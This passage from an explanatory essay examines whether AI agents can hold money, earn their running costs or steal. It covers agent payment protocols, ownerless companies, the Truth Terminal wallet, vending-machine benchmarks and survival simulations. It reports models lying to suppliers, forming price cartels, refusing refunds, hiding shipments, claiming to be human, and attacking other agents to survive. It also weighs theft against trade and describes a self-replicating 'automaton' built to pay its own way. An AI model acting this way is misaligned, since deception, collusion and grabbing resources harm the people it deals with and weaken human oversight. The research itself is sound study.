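7. The server sends the robot the analysis and a receipt.

The facilitator, not the robot, pays the blockchain's fee. The exchange takes a few seconds, and nobody has to open an account or approve the purchase. According to Base's developer documentation, any agent with money in its wallet can pay any service that uses x402, even if the two have never dealt with each other.

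Coinbase's *How x402 works*, a newer version of the guide, adds that sellers can accept many other tokens. Sellers can also set a maximum price and charge only for what the buyer uses.

Neither side has much protection if the other cheats. The server runs the analysis before the payment has settled, so the seller could end up unpaid. The robot could pay for a useless analysis, and it has no card company to ask for a refund. With only 2 cents at stake, either can accept the loss and deal with someone else next time. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point about small contracts, although they want courts to enforce them. An agent that has to pay a year's rent in advance takes a much bigger risk.

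### Paying with a person's permission

Banks and card companies are building systems for agents too, but these start with a person's consent. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login. The first version of AP2 supports credit and debit cards, with bank transfers and digital currencies to follow. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* lists Mastercard, American Express, PayPal and Coinbase among more than 60 supporters.

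AP2 relies on signed digital records called mandates. Suppose a woman wants her agent to buy a chess clock for less than $60 while she is at work. She signs an open checkout mandate, which describes what she wants, and an open payment mandate, which sets the budget and the card to use. When the agent finds a clock for $52, it produces closed versions of both, tied to that clock and that price. The shop receives the checkout mandate, and the companies that handle the card payment receive the payment mandate.

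If a $400 chess computer arrives instead, the records should show whether she asked for it, the agent exceeded its instructions or the shop sent the wrong thing.

| | Agent with its own key, using x402 | Agent with a card mandate under AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose money it spends | Whatever is at the address | The user's |
| Who has to consent | Whoever has the key | The user, within limits set beforehand |
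| What happens if the purchase goes wrong | The seller decides whether to give a refund | The card's usual dispute process, with signed records as evidence |
| How someone could stop it | Freeze the tokens or get hold of the key | Cancel the card |

AP2 and x402 can work together, and AP2's developers have published an example in which an agent pays through x402 under a user's mandate. Visa has its own Trusted Agent Protocol, and the payments company Stripe has developed another system with Tempo Labs. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security study of x402, names all of these systems and reports that x402 has by far the most traffic.

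An agent with a card mandate buys things for its user, and the mandate gives it no money of its own. To buy something for its own goals, it would have to deceive the user about the purchase, and it could take no more than she had authorised. Mandates therefore make agents safer to employ.

### How much agents really buy

FintecDaily reports that x402 had handled more than 165 million payments, worth over $50 million, by September 2026, according to figures the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis published that October. More than 138 million of the payments were on Base. About 87% of the payments were for 10 cents or less. The largest category of agent purchases was model inference, a form of compute in which the buyer pays an AI company to run a model and return its answer. Data and search services came next.

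Most of this traffic probably isn't real trade. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. They found 136.7 million, worth $44.1 million, and traced where the money came from and where it went afterwards:

| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
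| Back to the same wallet, or round a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in a linked group that isn't fully closed | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any group they could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In a November 2025 campaign, three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. In another case, someone put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address sent 98% of the money back to the funder.

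With x402, the facilitators cover the transaction fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate came to only about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. Anyone who wants a service to look popular, or who hopes for a reward linked to activity, can therefore make a huge number of payments to themselves for almost nothing, whereas a shop that did this by card would run up large fees.

The value of real purchases is very uncertain. At most $20.3 million was not provably circular, but this includes payments within linked groups, some of which may be a wallet company's internal bookkeeping for real customers. Only $187,861 demonstrably went from an apparently independent payer to a service in Coinbase's public catalogue. These totals put real purchases between about $670 and $72,000 a day over the 280 days. The true figure could be well above the minimum because some sellers don't advertise in the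 catalogue.

The catalogue had 25,163 listings on Base, but these led to only 811 payment addresses, of which just 249 had ever received $10 or more.

Other counts differ widely. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found 11.6 million payments on Base, worth $639,049, from 16,892 buyers. It followed 21 facilitators, while Ling and colleagues followed 30. Ling and colleagues' total for June, which includes a rougher count for the Solana blockchain, is already higher than Chainalysis's total for September, so the two must be counting different things.

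One reason is that the blockchain doesn't label x402 payments. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the web request and the demand for payment happen off the blockchain, which records only an authorised transfer of USDC that could have had some other purpose. It also doesn't record whether an AI agent, a simple script or a person started the payment. None of these counts therefore measures how much agents spend for goals of their own.

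### Where the money stops working

An agent that holds crypto tokens can spend them only with people who accept them. It can buy model inference and data this way, and it can hire people through RentAHuman, which pays its workers in stablecoins. But most landlords, electricity companies, employees and sellers of computer hardware want ordinary money. An agent that earned $5,000 in USDC would usually have to exchange it for dollars before it could pay a month's rent on a shop.

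Exchanges that do this generally have to identify their customers, as do the banks that receive the dollars. Large cloud companies usually want a named customer too, and are likely to ask more questions about a big order for computing power than a small one. These checks matter most for the purchases that would make an agent much more powerful. Someone can sell an agent 2 cents' worth of analysis without caring who it is, but a company leasing it a data centre will want to know who will pay the rent next year.

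The issuer of a stablecoin can usually freeze the tokens at a particular address, for example after a court order. An agent at that address would still have its key but couldn't spend the tokens. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can freeze it this way. But according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, almost all x402 payments are in USDC, a stablecoin, so an agent that avoided stablecoins would have few sellers to choose from.

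Public ledgers also make it hard for a wallet's operator to hide. Ling and colleagues grouped the wallets making x402 payments on Base by where their money came from, and found that three operators accounted for half of the payments. Before the grouping, half seemed to come from 112 different wallets. The three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times had received their first funds from the exchanges Binance and Gate. An investigator with legal authority could ask those exchanges who their customers were.

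Tracing can link wallets to each other without revealing who controls them, and it may be too slow to stop a thief who spends the money at once.

### Companies and trusts

An agent with cryptocurrency can pay a landlord who accepts it, but can't sign the lease. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes how someone could get around this by putting the agent in charge of a limited liability company (LLC), a common and flexible form of American business.

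The founder sets up an LLC with herself as the only member, or owner. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever the software decides, transfers the software and its computers to the company, and then resigns. This leaves a company with no owners that can sign contracts, own property, sue and be sued through the decisions of a program. It still has to obey the law, and a state could go to court to dissolve it. The software would also have to know when to hire a lawyer, or the company could lose any lawsuit by failing to appear.

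Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, disputes this reading of the law. According to Bayern, Scherer's objection is that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. Bayern replies that the founder could set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. He adds that only one state would have to permit such companies, since other states generally accept the rules of the state where a company was formed.

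Bayern has also argued, on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), that a company without members isn't really necessary, because a single cooperative person could remain the owner and let software make every decision. In an interview on the Cambridge Blog (2021), he said that new laws in Vermont and Wyoming came close to protecting the arrangements he describes.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepts that Bayern's method works, and this worries him. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he wrote that humanity's survival may depend on rejecting it. He and Bayern disagree mainly about whether the law should allow the method.

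Bayern's companies would still have to deal with banks, which normally ask who owns or controls a business before opening an account. Once the founder resigns, the company no longer has the person a bank would want to identify. An ownerless company could legally own a building, but it might have to find a seller who would accept cryptocurrency.

Delaware is considering a proposal for an "artificial intelligence company" that could hold property and take on debts through an AI agent's decisions, with a person or an ordinary company as its one member. According to *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, from The Innovation Attorney, a contract would bind the company only if its compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority. An article in Fortune (2026) supports the idea because people harmed by an agent would have a definite company to sue. The article also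 expresses doubt that banning such businesses would work.

A trust is another possibility, which Bayern mentions only briefly. A trustee, who may be a person or a company, legally owns the money and has to use it for the trust's purpose, which could be to keep an agent running. But the trustee has the legal power to spend, so the agent would depend on the trustee to carry out its requests.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers cases where nobody can trace an agent to an owner. Property law relies on connecting things to people, and it can give abandoned property to someone new when the original owner can't be found. A court could do this with an abandoned agent's wallet. The new owner would have a legal right to the money but might be unable to get it without the key, unless the issuer agreed to help.

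### Who controls Truth Terminal's wallet

Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the researcher Andy Ayrey, is the AI system most often described as a millionaire in its own right. Ayrey built it by training an open model, Llama 70B, on his conversations with a version of Claude Opus, and it posts strange jokes and prophecies on X. In October 2024 someone created a cryptocurrency token, GOAT, based on its jokes. The chatbot endorsed the token, the price rose sharply, and the GOAT that people had sent to its wallet was soon worth more than a million dollars.

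Supporters then sent the agent many other tokens, hoping it would promote them. Index.vn puts the wallet's value at about $40 million at one point, although the date it gives is six months before GOAT existed. Any such figure is also only a value on paper, because selling millions of dollars' worth of a joke token at once would drive the price down.

Calling Truth Terminal a "millionaire" understates how much Ayrey controls. In an interview with Zarinah Agnew, published as *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he said that he chooses among the continuations the model produces and steers it towards the interesting ones. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* likewise reports that the AI wrote the posts but Ayrey approved them.

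Ayrey also managed the wallet himself, according to his statement in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, and said he would move it to a trust or something similar. He personally owned 1.25 million GOAT that other people had given him, so posts he approved could affect his own wealth. He said he had not traded since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the chatbot worked for trading to be fair.

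ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that a foundation now manages the wallet, and that a finance committee discusses with Ayrey how to handle its tokens without disturbing their prices. Ayrey sees this arrangement as temporary and ultimately wants Truth Terminal to be an autonomous entity.

Truth Terminal may still have some influence over the money. Ayrey told Agnew that its humour had persuaded him to do things on its behalf, and he reportedly discussed spending proposals with it. He compared the arrangement to "the trust fund of a child star", where the child can ask for money but can't withdraw it. The case shows that a chatbot can attract a fortune without stealing anything, but it is poor evidence that an agent can control a fortune, because people chose its posts, kept its keys and traded its tokens.

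### Whether digital money favours trade or theft

An agent that can't hold money has little reason to sell its work or steal money. Digital money gives it more reason to do both, because it can use that money to buy from strangers in seconds. If it gets someone else's key, it can spend that person's savings just as quickly, and no bank will reverse the payment.

The inequality from the models of conflict shows how these effects compete. Suppose an agent is considering a theft of $100,000. The attempt would cost it $1,000, and failure would cost it a further $50,000. These figures are invented, and the last column gives the chance of success above which theft pays better than trade:

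| Situation | Value of honest trade | Stolen money it could use | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can spend stolen money but can't trade | 0 | $100,000 | 34% |
| It can do both freely | $20,000 | $100,000 | 47% |
| It can trade, but checks block most stolen money | $20,000 | $30,000 | 89% |

Being able to trade makes theft less attractive to an AI agent, but blocking stolen money has a much larger effect here. Today's checks don't always distinguish stolen money from earned money. For example, an exchange that requires a passport will turn away an agent with no legal identity whether it earned its tokens or stole them.

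For now, an agent could also get money faster by theft than by trade. At a profit of 1 cent per sale, it would need five million sales to earn $50,000, while stealing one badly protected key could give it that much at once. It would have trouble spending the stolen money on a lease or a large hardware order, but it could buy millions of small services before anyone froze the tokens.

Having a recognised company could make an AI agent more likely to trade than to use force, as Salib and Goldstein hope property rights would. If the company had a named member, it could deposit its honest earnings in a bank and rent servers under its own name. Stolen tokens would be harder to use this way, because the bank could ask where they came from and the ledger might allow them to be traced to the victim.

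## Whether AI agents can earn enough to pay their own costs

A wallet or a company is of little use to an agent with no income. An agent that starts with nothing has to sell its work before it can buy anything, and it uses compute while it works. It can therefore support itself by trade only if its sales bring in more than it costs to run.

### The break-even sum

An agent breaks even when

income from sales = compute + tools + hired help

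If an agent resells goods, its income here is what remains after it has paid for them. It can spend any income beyond its own costs on its goal. If its income doesn't cover those costs, someone has to make up the difference or the agent stops.

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes. An agent that reads 50 million tokens a day and writes 2 million would pay $240 a day, $200 for reading and $40 for writing. Agents read much more than they write because at each step the model usually has to reread the record of the earlier steps.

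Suppose the agent also pays $20 for software and $100 for a few hours of someone's help each day, which brings its costs to $360 a day. If it runs a shop and spends 60 cents of every dollar of sales on stock, it has to sell $900 worth of goods a day to break even.

The compute bill depends heavily on the model and on how the agent uses it. OpenAI charges 90% less for text that the model has recently read and stored, and 25% more for storing it in the first place. This table gives the daily bill for the same 52 million tokens:

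| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the full price | $240 | $600 |
| 45 million of the tokens read from storage | $83 | $208 |

Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review by early testers, puts the cost of using Astra as a software engineer at under $6 an hour, or under $144 a day for an agent that runs nonstop. Many programmers charge more than that for two or three hours, so an agent could easily cover its costs if it found enough customers and satisfied them with good work, which is the harder part.

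### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs, which runs Luna's shop, has tested this longest. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by the company's founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, models ran a simulated vending machine, and some early runs went badly wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. It treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it couldn't restock the machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, announced by email that the business was closing, and later complained about "unauthorized fees".

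Vending-Bench 2, the current version, gives a model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can without help. The model finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, orders stock and sets prices. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers ask for refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

Results have improved quickly. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported an average of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from September, gives the balances and compute bills below. The last column subtracts the bill and the original $500:

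| Model | Average final balance | Compute for one run | Profit after compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, Astra ends the year $1,087 ahead of GPT-6 Sol, but only $381 ahead after compute costs. Astra's margin of error on the leaderboard is $1,074, so the difference may be due to chance. Newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5.

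All three models earned many times their compute bill. GPT-6 Sol earned $13,824 a year, or only about $38 a day, which covered its costs because running a vending machine takes very little compute. On that income, the agent with the $240 daily bill would have gone bankrupt.

The simulated profits may also be too high or too low. A simulated helper fills the machine, but a real one would need to be paid. At $40 a visit, two visits a week would reduce GPT-6 Sol's profit by $4,160 over a year. But *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unofficial summary, reports that the model's instructions mention a charge of $100 per million tokens written. If the simulation deducts that charge, the balances already account for some of the compute cost.

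Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Astra made about a quarter of that. The estimate is for a good plan, not the score of a person who took the test.

AI agents also compete with ordinary software. *AutoVend* (2026) tests agents on a network of vending machines that share a warehouse and need a paid visit for every restocking. Four of the five agents did worse than a program that managed the stock by fixed rules. A rule such as "order twenty cans when ten are left" needs almost no compute, so a business owner might choose it even over an agent that made slightly more from sales.

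### Lying, price-fixing and refused refunds

Some of the simulated profit came from dishonest dealing. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its written reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose.

In one run that Andon Labs describes, Opus 5.5 understated the prices of its past orders by about a fifth when it told a new supplier what its previous distributor had charged. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and its supplier had refused a discount. It told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price. The agent still bought the soda, so the deal combined exchange with deception.

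GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen do so. It kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments. It refused most refunds, and Opus 5.5 refused refunds too.

In the Arena version of the test, several models run machines at the same location, and some have fixed prices. Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to raise prices, and bottled water went up to $3. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

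Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports that in other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price-fixing agreement and calling it "market stabilization".

Dishonesty was not necessary for high earnings. Astra made the most money of any model, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. Fable 5 started every cartel in its Arena games and still finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. But models differ in many ways besides honesty, so comparing them can't show how much lying raised earnings. A better test would run the same model with and without a strict instruction to be honest.

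The set-up probably encourages cheating, because the instructions stress profit and the models often recognise that the people they deal with are simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip one payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) likewise cautions that, although Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers in the test, this doesn't prove that it would do so in a live business.

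Models also had different reasons for behaving well. Andon Labs reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down collusion because it valued integrity, while Opus 4.8 seemed to fear the consequences. Opus 4.8 called one proposed agreement "risky and probably against the rules". An agent that is honest because it fears the consequences is like Barnett's paperclip maker, and might cheat if it thought nobody would notice.

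### Real shops

Selling to real people has proved much harder. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius sold snacks and novelties to staff at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and did not have to raise capital, because the companies set up the shop.

The AI agent Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it lost money. It let employees talk it into steep discounts and at one point claimed to be human. Anthropic concluded that if it were going into the vending business, it would not hire Claudius.

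By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven agent-run machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that they had sold over $14,000 of goods in total, or about $2,000 per machine, before subtracting the cost of stock. The agents decided what to sell and at what price, and could pay Andon Labs a fee to order goods or fill the machines.

The second phase of Project Vend used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including software for keeping track of customers. It also added a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weekly losses largely disappeared as this phase went on. Since both the models and the tools changed, the improvement can't be credited to the models alone.

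The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that people could still manipulate the agent and that it ran into legal problems. Most of the customers were colleagues of the people running the experiment, and many of them wanted it to be interesting. The store might not make a profit if its customers were less friendly or if it had to pay the full cost of compute and staff time.

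An AI agent faced less friendly customers in December 2025, when it ran a kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's office with a starting balance of $1,000. Another agent acted as its chief executive. The kiosk went bankrupt after the agents bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and journalists manipulated the agent running the kiosk into giving away all its stock.

Luna's shop in San Francisco has far higher fixed costs. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or about $247 a day. According to a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, the shop lost about $13,000 early on, and Luna estimated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even.

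By September, Luna's original $100,000 was down to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon and wrote that its revenue was far below the cost of its tokens. Some of the $40,000 must have paid for stock and for the painters and builders Luna hired at the start. If the shop kept losing money at the same average rate, about $8,000 a month, the remaining $60,000 would last until the following spring.

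People also do much of the managing. Felix Carson, the employee who disliked having an AI boss, said it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI kept a checklist. The reporter had to buy a drink from Luna by telephone, although Carson was at the counter and could have sold it faster. In this case, the agent increased the shop's costs, and the shop still needed an assistant.

Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running Andon Labs' café in Stockholm before a GPT model took over, according to *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a summary by the software vendor ZenML.

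The models in these shops were mostly weaker than Astra, which may explain some of the losses. But the simulation also leaves out much of what went wrong in the shops. A simulated machine costs $2 a day to keep open and always has customers who want soda. Luna had to choose products for a neighbourhood that already had many other shops, and it owed rent even if no customers came.

### Freelance work

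An AI agent could earn money by selling designs, computer code or data analysis over the internet. It wouldn't need to rent a shop or hold stock, and it would need almost no starting capital.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that human freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. The researchers gave the agents the client's brief and files, so the agents didn't have to find work or negotiate a fee. Human evaluators judged that a reasonable client would accept the best agent's work on only 2.5% of the projects.

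Suppose clients pay $200 per project, but only for acceptable work. An agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time earns an average of $5 per attempt, so it loses money if an attempt uses more than $5 of compute. If it succeeded half the time, it could spend up to $100 per attempt without losing money. In practice, the first agent would also run out of clients, because it would fail 39 of every 40.

That score dates from October 2025, when the strongest models were much weaker than Astra. It helps explain why agents could not cover their costs by freelancing then, but it is a poor guide to what they could earn now. Freelance scores have probably risen since, as Vending-Bench scores have risen rapidly. We can't infer by how much, because drawing a usable floor plan is very different from ordering soda for a vending machine.

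### Agents that must pay or stop

Most of these agents could lose money for months because someone else covered the loss. In 2026 a developer known as Sigil published the automaton, software meant to work without such support, as part of a project named Conway. An automaton is supposed to run continuously without a human operator, improve and copy itself, and pay for its own computer. Sigil says it "stops existing" if it cannot pay.

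This describes the software's purpose and isn't evidence that any automaton has covered its costs. Sigil also says that the project's hosting service, Conway Cloud, is expanding and has bought more servers. That may mean that many people are trying the software, but it doesn't show that the automatons are profitable, because their owners could be paying the bills.

An automaton's balance isn't enough to establish its earnings, because money arriving in its wallet might be a customer's payment or a top-up from the owner. One person can also easily be both customer and owner, as the circular payments on x402 showed. An auditor would have to identify the customers, find out what they received, and subtract everything the owner had contributed.

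Counting only the agents still running would overstate how often agents can pay their own costs. Suppose 100 people each give an agent $50, and each agent costs $5 a day to run. After ten days, 97 agents have sold nothing and run out of money, while the other three are each making a profit of $5 a day. All the surviving agents are profitable, but together they would need almost eleven months to earn back the $4,850 the others spent.

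An agent that stops running when it can't pay its bills has a reason to earn money, but not necessarily to earn it honestly. An automaton with $3 left and a $5 bill due tomorrow has almost nothing to lose by cheating a customer tonight, because if the fraud fails, it stops, as it would have anyway. Companies close to bankruptcy have a similar incentive to gamble. An automaton with several months' savings would have more reason to protect its reputation, so a larger starting balance might make such agents safer to deal with.

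### Competition among copies

An agent that earned high profits might not keep earning them for long, because anyone can start another copy of the same model. Suppose a market report takes $6 of compute to produce and human analysts charge $300 for it. The first agent could charge $200 and keep $194. A second copy could offer the same report for $150, and a third for $100. Each copy gains by undercutting the others as long as the price is above $6, so the price would keep falling towards $6.

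The same thing happens among people, but much more slowly. Training another analyst takes years, and analysts won't work for less than they can earn elsewhere. A new copy of an agent needs no training and can start work as soon as compute is available. If demand for compute exceeded supply, its price would rise, but the extra money would go to whoever owned the computers.

Customers could also go directly to the AI company. Someone who can use Astra as an engineer for $6 an hour has little reason to pay $50 an hour to an independent agent that runs on Astra. The independent agent has to offer something extra, such as a good record with that customer. An agent running a stolen copy of its own model on rented hardware might undercut the company, because its price wouldn't have to include the company's profit margin. But it would have stolen the model in order to trade, and other stolen copies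 could undercut it.

Better models would push prices down further. GPT-6 Sol reaches 93% of Astra's balance on Vending-Bench at about an eighth of the compute cost. An agent tied to an older, more expensive model can't match prices at which a rival still makes a profit. If the agent's goal depends on its own model's weights, switching to a better model might mean handing its business to an agent with a different goal.

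The Arena games give a small example of what competition can do. None of the three models in the September games took part in price-fixing, and all of them earned less when they shared a location than when they ran alone:

| Model | Alone | Against the other two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

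The models stayed well above break-even, but there were only three machines and four games, and the models weren't copies of each other. With thirty machines at the same location, there might be no profit left to share. Agents could avoid this by forming a cartel, so they have more reason to fix prices as their number grows. But a larger cartel is harder to hold together, because each member can win customers by secretly charging less.

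An agent would be better protected if it owned something its copies could not easily get, such as a lease on a busy corner, exclusive data or a long record of satisfied customers. Most of these take money or time to acquire, so the first successful agents would have an advantage over later ones.

If an agent's work sold for only the cost of its compute, the agent could keep running but would have nothing to spend on its goal. The agent that wants paperclips could write market reports all year without gaining any paperclips. This would also make theft more tempting. In the earlier example of stealing $100,000, losing the income from honest trade would lower the chance of success needed for theft to pay better from 47% to 34%.

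## What AI agents do when they can buy, deceive or steal

Researchers have studied how AI agents get resources by putting them in small simulated economies where they need some resource to keep running. Few of these simulations let an agent choose between buying something and stealing it, so most of the evidence covers one option or the other.

### Trading without being told to

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested whether agents would exchange resources without being given a strategy. They ran 24 simulated worlds for 25 days each, with six identical agents per world based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent started with 38 units of energy. It lost 3 units a day, plus a little more each time it called its model, and shut down permanently when it ran out. An agent that did nothing would last less than two weeks.

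Agents could gain energy by solving computer security puzzles. Each world offered three puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, so there was not enough work for everyone. The agents could also send messages, hold elections and give each other energy. Most had an instruction to survive, but their instructions didn't cover whether to be honest, keep promises, pay for help, cooperate or exploit each other.

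In the 12 main worlds, the agents made 86 transfers, or about one for every nine days an agent was running. The transfers came to 135 units of energy, a seventh of what the agents had produced. In two of the worlds, the agents made no transfers.

Many of these transfers were closer to help than to trade. In 34 cases, the recipient had too little energy for its next daily charge, and 32 of those transfers were large enough to cover it. Zhang and Shang also counted 18 loans in which the borrower sent energy back within a day. The agents had little reason to buy in the ordinary sense, because energy was their only resource.

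The agents could, however, trade votes for work. In half of the main worlds, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles, and candidates made ten promises of work to possible supporters. Agents received the promised puzzle in four cases, and they completed three swaps of a vote for a puzzle. In one world, a candidate offered another agent one of the three puzzles for its support, won, and gave all three to others. It later admitted breaking its promise. No court could make it pay damages, whereas one could under Salib and Goldstein's proposal.

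Exchange seems to have depended on what energy could do for the agents. When Zhang and Shang made energy a number that no longer kept agents running, transfers fell from 41 in the matching worlds to one, though agents still competed for puzzles. In a world with no puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages and transferred nothing. Removing the instruction to survive had little effect on the number of transfers. These comparisons involve only a few worlds each, but they suggest that agents responded to their circumstances as well as to the wording of their instructions.

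None of these agents could steal, because energy moved only when its holder sent it. Leaders could take more than their share of the work, and those who controlled the puzzles assigned themselves more than powerless leaders received by chance. The experiment therefore shows that agents can develop exchange on their own, but not that they prefer it to theft.

### Barter and tolerated theft

An older experiment produced both trade and theft. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) used small neural networks that had read no human text and learned only by trial and error. Four agents gathered fruit on one side of a map and greens on the other. An agent earned 0.1 points per step for eating one kind of food and 1 point for eating both. Agents incurred a heavy penalty for being in the dark away from a campfire,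 so most returned to it each evening with only one kind of food.

The agents had no command for trading. They could only drop half a unit of food or pick up whatever was on their square. For about 55,000 rounds of training, they sat by the fire and exchanged nothing. Then they discovered that two agents could each drop some food, change places and pick up what the other had left.

This method protected them from cheats, because each agent could go back for its food if its partner dropped nothing. Garbus and Pollack took control of individual agents and tried to cheat their usual partners, but every partner took its food back. But when an agent from another pair interfered, it took food from seven of the eight pairs.

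In one of the first five runs, an agent began paying an outsider to stay away. It dropped some greens for the outsider and traded with its partner while the outsider collected them. When the researchers stopped the payment, the outsider got in the way of the trade. Paying made sense because half a unit of food was worth about 0.5 points and a swap gained about 4.5.

Biologists call this tolerated theft: an owner gives up some food because defending it would take more effort than the food is worth. It appeared in four of the 15 runs with the full night-time penalty. Exchange and something close to extortion can therefore develop together, even in agents that have learned neither from people. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing and then trained further in how to behave, so these runs are a poor guide to how often language models would steal.

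### When the only choice is to take or die

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language model agents on a grid where they could look for energy, share it, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions set no goal. In the most extreme test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no other energy on the map. Standing still used 1 unit per step, so an agent could last about 20 steps on its own energy, or at most 40 if it killed the other.

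| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was in a game | Shared energy (no mention of a game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |

One attacker wrote to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

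All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests about six trials per model. If a model attacked nobody in six trials, its true attack rate could still be almost 40%. All these models are at least a year old.

Trade could not have helped either agent, because both had the same resource and neither could produce more. The attacks therefore show that some models would kill another simulated agent to survive a little longer, but not that they would choose force over a workable deal.

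GPT-4o attacked less when one sentence told it that it was playing a game. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct. But if one sentence can change an agent's behaviour this much, the agent may just be continuing whatever kind of story its instructions suggest.

Scarcity can't explain all the harm agents do in such tests. The agents in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) could share resources fairly, transfer them to help others, or exploit them in ways that harmed people. Some models almost never chose exploitation, while others chose it up to 36 times in one simulation, even when resources were plentiful.

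What an agent does also depends on its instructions. In *Survival Games* (2025), a robot controlled by a language model shares limited food with two simulated people. In one version, its instructions are to keep everyone alive. In another, they are to put its own survival first, even at the people's expense. A robot that steals in the second version is doing what it was told, so its theft is weak evidence of what it would do with neutral instructions.

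Agents may also create their own restraints. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an experiment called Artificial Leviathan, in which self-interested agents began without a government. They made agreements, gave an authority the power to enforce them, and reached a stable and prosperous arrangement.

### A town where theft was illegal but possible

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) comes closer to offering agents a real choice. The experiment placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. They needed credits to recharge their energy and would die if it ran out. Each agent began with three credits and could earn more by persuading the others, at regular meetings, that its recent work deserved a grant. It could also ask for credits, receive them as payment, or steal them from an agent in the same place.

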